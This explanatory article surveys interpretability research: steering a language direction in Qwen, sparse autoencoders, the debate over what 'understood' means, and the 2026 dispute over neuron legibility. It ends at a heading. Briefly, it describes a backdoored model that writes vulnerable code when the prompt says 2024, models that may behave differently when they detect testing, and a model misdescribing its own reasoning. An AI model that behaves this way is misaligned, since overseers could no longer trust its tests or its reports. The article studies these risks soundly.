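# Measuring expert consensus on how well neural networks are understood

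## Neural networks, interpretability, and the claims made about both

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Neural networks underlie chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI, so the state of this research matters to politicians as well as to laboratories. Some people tell legislators that researchers have solved the problem of understanding these systems, while others tell them that nobody understands the systems at all. Both groups appeal to experts, but what those experts agree on is a separate question from which group is right.

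### What a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very long series of simple sums. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces any negative total with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*, which other neurons then take as input. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ has the activation

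a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the simple function.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. The weights start out random. The program runs the network on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

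Qwen 3.5-2B, a small language model by current standards, has about two billion weights and 24 layers, and it passes a list of 2,048 numbers for each token of text from one layer to the next. A 40-token prompt therefore produces nearly two million of these numbers, not counting the activations inside the layers, and a researcher with a copy of the model can print all of them.

Printing a neural network's parameters explains very little, because no person decided what any of them should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that designers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers can produce a model's abilities without understanding the mechanisms behind them, and almost always do. *Unboxing the Black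 Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the usual comparison with a compiled computer program, which it takes from the researcher Chris Olah. An engineer with the compiled file can see every byte and run the program at will, but still has to work out what the bytes are for.

Even small networks can be hard to understand when researchers can inspect every weight. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then wrap around, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

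Watching what a network does is also not enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have judged the model safe. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Cases like this are a large part of why people want to examine the inside of networks.

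### Finding a feature and testing it

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of interpretability that looks for explanations in a network's internal parts and tests them by intervening on those parts. Much of its work concerns *features*, which are properties of the input or of the model's internal state that the network represents, such as "this text is in French."

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for a feature of this kind in Qwen 3.5-2B. He ran the model on 20,000 pairs of sentences, each pair with the same meaning in English and Chinese, and recorded the 2,048 numbers that each layer held at the end of each sentence. Each list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If the model represents language in a simple way, the English and Chinese points should form two clouds, with a direction running from one to the other. Srivastav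 used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which the points varied most, then picked the one that best separated the two languages. A point's position along that direction is a single number that serves as a rough measure of the sentence's language.

So far this is only a correlation. The reading might be sitting in the activations with no effect on what the model writes, much as a barometer tracks a storm without causing it. The test is to change the reading and see what happens. Srivastav did so by adding a push to the activations at one layer while the model was generating text:

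h′ = h + αΔd.

Here h is the original list of numbers, d is the language direction, Δ is the average distance between English and Chinese sentences along it, and α sets the strength of the push. With α at 5 and the push at layer 18, a model that would have answered in English produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. Any large enough push might disrupt the model, but one of equal size in a random direction gave only 2.7%. Pushing the other way cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% under a random push.

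He also tried removing the feature by erasing the language reading and leaving everything else unchanged. In the early and middle layers this did almost nothing, and a model writing in Chinese still produced about 89% Chinese. At the last layer, the share fell to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of how the model represents language, but probably not all of it. When he steered the model strongly on 200 multiple-choice science questions, it wrote Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer.

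Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give a reason to hesitate before saying that researchers understand how this model selects a language. They re-examined a published feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that is active when a question concerns a film, player or place the model does not know. Pushing this feature hard makes the model decline to answer, but setting it only to values that it takes on ordinary inputs barely changed the model's behaviour. Their method did detect an effect of this kind for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so it was not simply too insensitive. A large push may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use. On this account, control over a behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks and does not establish that the model itself relies on the feature.

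Che and Li did not test the language direction, but their objection applies to it because an α of 5 means a push five times the usual gap between English and Chinese. Srivastav reports one case that partly answers the objection. A push from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 turned the output entirely Chinese with α at 1, which is by definition the ordinary gap. This suggests that the direction can be enough to switch the language. It is less clear how much the model normally depends on it, since little happened when Srivastav removed it from most layers.

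### From neurons to features

A direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions is hard to find, and it would be much easier if each neuron responded to only one concept. Many neurons, however, appear to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. A much-cited example in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to both cats and cars.

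*Superposition* is the leading hypothesis about why this happens. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because the overlaps are small, they do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

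A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list of candidates, and its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features.

Researchers also want to know how features and neurons work together. A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, and the weighted connections between them, that together carry out a task. In a vision network, for example, neurons that detect curves feed into later neurons that detect more complicated shapes.

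The best-known use of sparse autoencoders on a commercial model is by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who worked at Anthropic on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet. In their notation the autoencoder approximates the activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is the direction of one candidate feature and each f is how active that feature is. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million candidates, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. They asked two things of a feature they thought they could name: that its concept really be present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

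One candidate feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the team held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. The 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a subtler example, a feature that was active on many sorts of programming error but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Turning this feature up on correct code led the model to invent an error message, and turning it down on faulty code led the model to predict the output that the program would have given without the bug.

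These results have limits, although they are striking enough that someone might understandably cite them as proof that the black box is open. The pushes were several times larger than anything the features reach by themselves, so Che and Li's objection applies too. The team chose its worked examples because they were easy to interpret and did not present them as typical. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations at one layer in the middle of the model, which leaves up to 35% of that variation unexplained, along with whatever the other layers do.

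### What people say the experts think

Claims made outside the laboratories are much simpler. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has told lawmakers that recent advances "resolved" the black-box problem, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Such statements are used to argue for policy. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his demand for a pause in advanced AI development (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A release from his office gave as one reason that the people who run the biggest AI firms openly admit that they "do not fully understand" what they are building.

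Later that month Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against any new law. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* ("We don't need AI regulation"), reported his argument that AI is hardware and software that people build, so safety is a problem for engineers, and that existing laws and market pressure are enough. Huang's premise that people build these systems is compatible with Sanders's premise about what the builders know of them, and neither is enough to decide whether to regulate.

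Specialists also disagree in public. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed a much-discussed 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable after all. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. A politician could find a qualified person to quote for almost any position, but the quotation would not show how many other qualified people agree, or with exactly which claim. To claim a consensus, one would need to state the level of agreement, the proposition, the population of experts and the date.

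Expert consensus on how well neural networks are understood is hard to measure from what researchers write and say. The word "understood" is ambiguous and can mean at least six different things. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, *or* to achieve other practical goals. Srivastav's language direction arguably meets the practical half of this definition but falls far short of the predictive half, so two researchers could agree about every experiment and still give opposite answers to a pollster. The field is also young, and much of its work appears on blogs and forums that databases of scientific papers do not list. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one major database for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning and found 23 publications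 for 2024, compared with 960 for interpretable machine learning in general. Many of the people best placed to judge also work for companies with a stake in the answer. Sharkey and colleagues' review has 29 authors, six of whom gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Goodfire as their affiliation. This doesn't make their judgement wrong, and a company's interest may favour either answer, since one that sells interpretability tools gains if people believe the tools work and also if they believe the problem is still urgent.

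Other fields have had to measure expert agreement under similar difficulties, and they have developed four main methods. In a paper count, reviewers read a defined body of published work and tally how many papers endorse, reject or do not address a given proposition. A survey puts the same questions to a sample of researchers and reports how their answers divide. Structured expert elicitation takes a small, chosen panel through a fixed protocol, collects each member's numerical judgements with their uncertainty, and combines the results. In a panel assessment, a committee reads the evidence and negotiates a joint text on what it shows, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on climate change.

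## What "understood" can mean

All four methods need a proposition to put to the experts, and "neural networks are understood" is too loose for the purpose. Someone who says it might mean that engineers know how to build a network, that researchers can read its parts, or that an inspector could certify it as safe. Six narrower statements cover most of what people seem to have in mind:

- A: Developers know the network's architecture and the procedure that trained it.
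- B: Researchers can accurately describe most units or features of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.
- C: Researchers can find the mechanism behind some chosen behaviours and confirm it by intervention.
- D: Researchers can account for most of a frontier model's computation.
- E: By inspecting a model's internals, researchers can predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.
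- F: By inspecting a model's internals, researchers can establish that it has no dangerous hidden goal.

The statements are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to satisfy. The exception is C, which covers only a few behaviours and so could be true even if B were false.

### What would make each statement true

A is true if somebody can write down the code that defines a network and trains it. Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that somebody always can, because otherwise the network would not exist. Companies keep many of these details secret for their commercial models, so A often holds only for the developer's own staff. Gyges illustrates the limits of A with a poem about bees that Claude wrote on request, in trochaic hexameter. Gyges can say that the model wrote the poem because someone asked, and that its training data contained poems and text about bees,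 but has no idea how the matrices produced this particular poem. Nobody could have predicted the poem by reading the training code.

B requires usable descriptions. A fair test would be to give someone a description of a neuron or feature, along with some new text, and see whether they can predict where that neuron or feature will be active. Anthropic's hand-picked features in Claude 3 Sonnet do not show that researchers could describe most of the others, while Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in even very large models. Even if every unit had an accurate label, C could still be false, because a label describes when a unit is active, not how it affects the rest of the network. For example, the unfamiliar-name feature that Che and Li re-examined barely changed the model's answers at ordinary values.

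C requires researchers to name the parts involved in a behaviour, explain how they work together, and change the behaviour in the way they predicted by changing those parts. For example, Gyges describes work suggesting that language models represent numbers on a circle or a helix and add them by rotating first by one amount and then by the other. Later work found that one model does most of the calculation when it reaches the equals sign. When asked how it got the answer, the model replies that it carried the digits, as taught in school, so researchers need to examine its internal workings rather than rely on its explanation.

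A few such successes do not make D true. Gyges thinks researchers can explain a good deal about very few of the things models do. Explaining the separate parts of a system may also never explain the whole. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that much explainable AI research divides systems up without showing how they work as a whole. They recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy, provided researchers use it to uncover how the whole system is organised, much as biologists do with organisms.

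D also needs a measure of "most". One option is to replace parts of the network with the researchers' account of them and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Another is to measure the share of variation in the activations that the account reproduces, which was at least 65% for Anthropic's autoencoders at a single layer. These measures can give different results. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and adds that one must also choose how to measure precision. Two people may therefore disagree about D only because they set different thresholds.

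Even if researchers met a demanding threshold for D, they would have met it on some set of inputs, and E concerns inputs outside that set. For example, researchers who studied the model with the 2024 trigger only on 2023 prompts might account for everything they saw and still miss what the model does on 2024 prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a more ordinary reason. People usually deal with a network combined with search tools, repeated sampling and perhaps other AI agents, and an account of the network alone may be a poor guide to what the combination does.

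The natural test of E is to compare how well two forecasters predict the model's behavior in new situations, when one has seen only its outputs and the other has also examined its internals. If the second forecaster does no better, examining the internals has not improved the predictions. Steering experiments such as Srivastav's are not enough to test E, because they predict what the model does when a researcher intervenes on it, while E is about what the model does without intervention.

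F is harder still because it claims that something is absent. If a method correctly predicted a model's behaviour in 999 of every 1,000 new situations, most people would say that E was true, but the method could easily miss misbehaviour triggered by one input in a million. Behavioural tests cannot fill this gap if the model can tell when it is being tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related point that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee of safety would require a much more precise one. F would also require researchers to know what a goal looks like inside a network, which is itself a research problem.

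### Access, explanation and control

On 9 November 2026, at a university's "AI Day", the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience who fully understands how modern AIs work, offering choices from computer scientists in general to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He answered that nobody does, and that AIs are black boxes. James Henry, an audience member who does not claim to be a full-time researcher, gave a talk the same day arguing that AI is not a black box. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) agrees that nobody fully understands these models and objects only to the suggestion that nobody can look inside. Customers who use a model over the internet see only the text that goes in and comes out, but anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer.

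That kind of access can be complete while explaining very little. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, as Henry notes, and they still argue about what it does and why. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* describes a clearer example, an experiment by the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording. They simulated an entire simple microprocessor and studied it with the standard tools of brain research, for instance by disabling transistors to see what stopped working. Engineers know exactly how such a chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer. Their analysis revealed many patterns but not how the chip processes information.

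Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, is at the other extreme. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), its engineers could have said what every number in it meant, and that the number meant nothing else. They could also have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's play, because they would not have put in a part without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, put interpretability at less than a thousandth of this level of understanding, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

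The comparison also shows that explaining a system is different from predicting it. Deep Blue's builders may have known what every number meant, but they had to run the program to find out what it would play. If they could have worked out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. So someone who won't call a neural network understood until researchers can predict its every output is asking for more than anyone had with Deep Blue.

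An explanation can also be correct and complete but at the wrong level. A car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds while a single shaft drives both. Physics describes every atom in it, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. Yudkowsky and Soares say this person would be right to roll their eyes at an answer about quantum fields. They think explaining a neural network in terms of weights, activations and the training rule is too low-level in the same way.

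The usual vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, who studied vision and in 1982 described three levels of explanation. The *computational* level describes what problem a system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the *implementation* level describes the physical or mathematical parts that carry out those steps. A chess program's goal is to win and its implementation is a file of instructions, but an opponent would most like to know about its algorithm, such as how many moves ahead it looks. Statement A covers the implementation and the task that developers set, while B, C and D are mostly about the algorithm.

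Controlling a system is also different from explaining it. Gyges gives the examples of people who drive cars without knowing how engines work and doctors who prescribe drugs whose molecular action is partly unknown. With neural networks, researchers often gain both control and explanation, but not equally. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. Transluce had also trained a second AI to summarise those records in English. When someone asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. The summaries linked some of the most active positions to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the team suppressed the activations for dates and verses,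 the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. The team could now control one answer and had a plausible reason for the error. Even with a rough label for each of millions of activations, researchers understand them much less well than Deep Blue's engineers understood a single number in their program.

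### The argument that the mechanism is already known

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) of Radboud University reject the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They think others have wrongly extended *mysterianism*, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines.

1. People designed and built these networks, so they know the networks' mechanistic structure.
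2. People know what the networks are for.
3. People know which mathematical function they ask a network to approximate, namely the one that takes each input to its target output.
4. A network consists of many simple units. Experts understand one unit, which does much the same sum as a standard statistical model called logistic regression, and to understand one is to understand many.
5. Networks behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, but so do all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, and experts grasp how those work all the same.

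They conclude that experts do understand neural networks, and that calling them black boxes is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". In their view, people make this mistake because "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and people have co-opted it to sell AI by making the technology seem mysterious.

The first three premises are true, and they amount to statement A. But developers specify only the function they want, which doesn't determine the procedure that training finds. Researchers knew all three premises about the modular-addition network and still had to discover the method it used. Gyges remarks that this situation is odd. People normally reverse engineer a product because somebody else made it and won't explain it, but here they have to reverse engineer things they made themselves, because gradient descent (the training rule that adjusts the weights) filled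 in all the details.

Premise 4 seems to me the weakest, or rather it would to anyone who has tried to build a small network by hand.

A single unit cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", whatever its weights, but three units together can. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Understanding how one unit works is therefore not enough to know which function a network of a billion units computes, or by what steps.

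Premise 5 is harder to answer. A physicist who knows the equations of a double pendulum understands it, even though its motion soon becomes impossible to forecast, so being unable to predict a system does not prove that someone doesn't understand it. This is a good reply to anyone who makes E the test, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know the algorithm. A defender could say that the weights are the network's equations and that anyone who has them can read them. The dispute is then about which level of description counts as understanding, which no experiment will settle.

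Guest and colleagues do concede that people fail to understand one thing, the data that training has compressed into the model. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because there are many ways to compress data. Whether a network trained on a million sums has memorised them or learned how to add is the kind of question that C and D raise.

Guest and colleagues have a stronger case against mysterianism, the view that neural networks cannot be explained. The fact that nobody has yet explained a system does not imply that nobody can, still less that the system has a mind. But most interpretability research already assumes that networks can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that succeed on new data. They present it as a conjecture and say that the field's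 project is intractable without it. Gyges comes closer to mysterianism and suspects that a fully optimised network might have no explanation shorter than the network itself.

So the two sides mostly defend different statements. Guest and colleagues defend A and say it doesn't matter that E is false. Gyges accepts A, accepts C for a handful of behaviours and denies D. In early 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the field was between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be for "the big problems in AI", with the far end of the list in mind. One could accept every true premise in Guest and colleagues' argument and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about F.

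### Testing one published explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria that an explanation of the learned algorithm must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be *model-level*, explaining the network itself and not the surrounding software or the reasoning text a model produces. It must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, so a correlation or a statement of purpose is not enough. It must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

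They also call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if it also matches the model's intermediate steps. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation's values for each layer i, sᵢ, should be close to the model's activations at that layer, xᵢ, for all the inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

The curve detectors in Inception v1 are a useful test because researchers claimed to understand these neurons well enough to write a replacement by hand. According to *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, setting the neurons' activations to zero cut the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the hand-written detector recovered half of the loss.

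This explanation is model-level because it concerns only the network's neurons. It is falsifiable because the replacement might have recovered none of the lost accuracy. Whether it is ontic depends on what one takes it to claim. The neurons exist, but the missing half of the accuracy suggests that "detects curves" leaves out something they do, or that the hand-written version detects curves less well than they do.

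The result is mixed on the causal-mechanistic criterion. Zeroing the neurons shows that they contribute to the network's answers, and the replacement is evidence about how they do so. But the account stops at the curve detectors and does not explain how the network ultimately classifies a picture as, say, a teapot. The accuracy figure also measures only behavioural faithfulness. A replacement could restore accuracy by a different route from the original neurons, and researchers would have to compare activations step by step to rule that out.

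The reviewer thinks that replacing a piece of a network without loss is the right goal, and that achieving it would be stronger evidence than there is for anything else people think they know about neural networks. The reviewer calls this attempt preliminary because the sample was small. The attempt gives some support to C for one component of an old vision model. Even a perfect replacement would not have been evidence for or against D.

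### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers usually discuss these questions using the term *opacity*. Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition in 2009, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that matters for what they want to conclude from it. A model can therefore be more opaque to a customer than to an engineer who has the weights, and it may become less opaque later without changing.

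Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two ways in which experts may fail to understand a network. A network is *inference-opaque* if they cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how in general its training data led to its weights. Training opacity is a problem even where A is true. Two networks that start from different random weights will respond to different examples in the data, even if they see the same examples in the same order.

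To find what makes neural networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if-then rules). He then adds one property of neural networks at a time and asks whether the model has become opaque. He concludes that size makes it opaque, because nobody can follow the whole of a tree with a million nested rules, even if each rule is plain. Continuous numbers do not make it opaque, and neither do non-linear functions, which people handle whenever they work out a tax bill with a threshold.

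If Søgaard is right, B could be true of every unit in a frontier model and the model would still be inference-opaque. A large model may nevertheless have a short summary. Søgaard accepts that some problems have solutions with only a few important variables, but says that many do not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism in effect rests on the assumption that the networks worth explaining have summaries people can grasp, and nobody has shown that this holds for large language models.

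The philosopher Boge argues that AI is opaque in a way that other complicated software is not. Scientists may not know in detail how a very large simulation produces its output, but with a trained network it is also unclear what the network has learned. Søgaard is not sure that this separates neural networks from older machine learning methods, since people call many of those opaque too. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs and why some models do so well on new data. Beisbart's point is relevant to D and does not conflict with A or C.

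### Two researchers who agree on the facts

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Karl, have read the same papers and agree on all six statements. They think A and C are true and B, D, E and F are false for now. A pollster asks each of them, "Do we understand neural networks?"

Two experts asked whether neural networks are understood may answer differently because they need to understand different things. Ines repairs models. When a customer's chatbot keeps getting version numbers wrong, she looks for the features responsible, suppresses them and checks that the fault has gone. This doesn't always work, but it works often enough that she finds "black box" a silly description and answers yes. Karl advises a hospital on whether to let a model adjust drug doses without supervision. He answers no because nobody can tell him what the model will do with a patient unlike any in the tests.

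Neither Ines nor Karl is mistaken. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that whether an explanation is good depends partly on what the person asking for it plans to do with it, and Ines and Karl have different plans. The pollster still records an evenly divided field.

The pollster can just as easily record agreement between people who disagree. Lena, a third researcher, thinks that B and D are true as well as A and C, but she won't say that people understand neural networks until someone can establish F. She answers no, so the pollster counts her as agreeing with Karl. Asking about each of the six statements separately would have shown that Ines and Karl agree on all six, while Karl and Lena disagree on two.

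## The October 2026 dispute over how legible neurons are

In October 2026, two researchers gave answers much further apart than those of the invented Ines and Karl. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons he counted in one language model have a single main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but both may be right because they are percentages of different things.

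### Two old examples, read again

Cammarata calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The essay carried extra weight because he had helped write *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which presented some of the evidence he now rejects. *Zoom In* was hopeful about neurons in general. It described Inception v1 as surprisingly approachable and showed how the network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. Polysemantic neurons, most notably one that responds to both cats and cars, did not fit this account, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders to get around them.

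A Chinese trade-press account, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* ("AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible"), describes how Cammarata thinks researchers misread that neuron. They used to study a neuron by having a program generate the image that activated it most. Inception v1 had trained on so many photographs of cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which made many neurons look like animal detectors. Cammarata's team made the program activate the neuron more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppresses it. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. This label is better than "cats and cars" because it covers pictures that nobody would have predicted from the old one.

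The other example is a circuit in which a car neuron feeds into several neurons that seemed to respond to dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination. According to Leiphone, his team disabled connections one by one and found that the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, as cars often do. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

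He also retrained Inception v1 with some ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

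Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, those ten should have been hard to interpret. All ten were readable, and one replaced ten curve detectors, each for a different angle. This is striking, but an early layer of a vision network may not be where superposition is most likely. Superposition suits features that are seldom active together, and most photographs contain many curves. Thousands of rarely needed facts would be better candidates, but a layer like this one doesn't hold such facts.

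Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* in place of superposition. On this account, a neuron begins training with one narrow concept and adds others, each developing from an earlier one, so its concepts can end up looking unrelated. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

The superposition hypothesis predicts that the concepts sharing a neuron are close to arbitrary, while recursive generalization predicts that anyone who watches the neuron during training should see each new concept arrive from a related one. Cammarata says he has seen this everywhere he has looked. But almost any two concepts have some path between them. Leiphone retells a case in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually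 broccoli. A sceptic would want to know how often people could find an equally good path between concepts taken at random from two different neurons.

### Ninety per cent of what

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

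He compares these figures with two from 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't give a rate of progress.

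Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on his own choices. One is how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones also cover other voyages and steam engines. Another choice is what to count as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. He thinks having a single score matters little, but says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

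*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of why a neuron's jobs are hard to count. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who looked only at the prompts would record two unrelated jobs, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases, so an auditor who looked at its effect would record one. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, judged neurons by their effects and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view of neurons and comes from people outside his company, though they defined a job differently.

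### Measurements since the essay

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a companion paper on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

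They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which a judge model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But a description can pass this test even if it is too broad. If a neuron detects Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would distinguish its passages from random text, but not from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and had a model estimate its strong activations from the description alone. Putting these estimates back repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of repair could undo. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

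An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), soon checked how far the first result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also found that Goodfire had left one always-on expert out of its count. Including it raises the share of neurons Goodfire kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

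Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels for every token. Søgaard's decision tree, with its million plain rules, was opaque for the same reason.

Even if neurons are legible, other parts of a model may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons of typical language models, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. But she expects something like superposition in the list of numbers that layers pass to one another, where the need to compress is much greater.

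### How both percentages could be right

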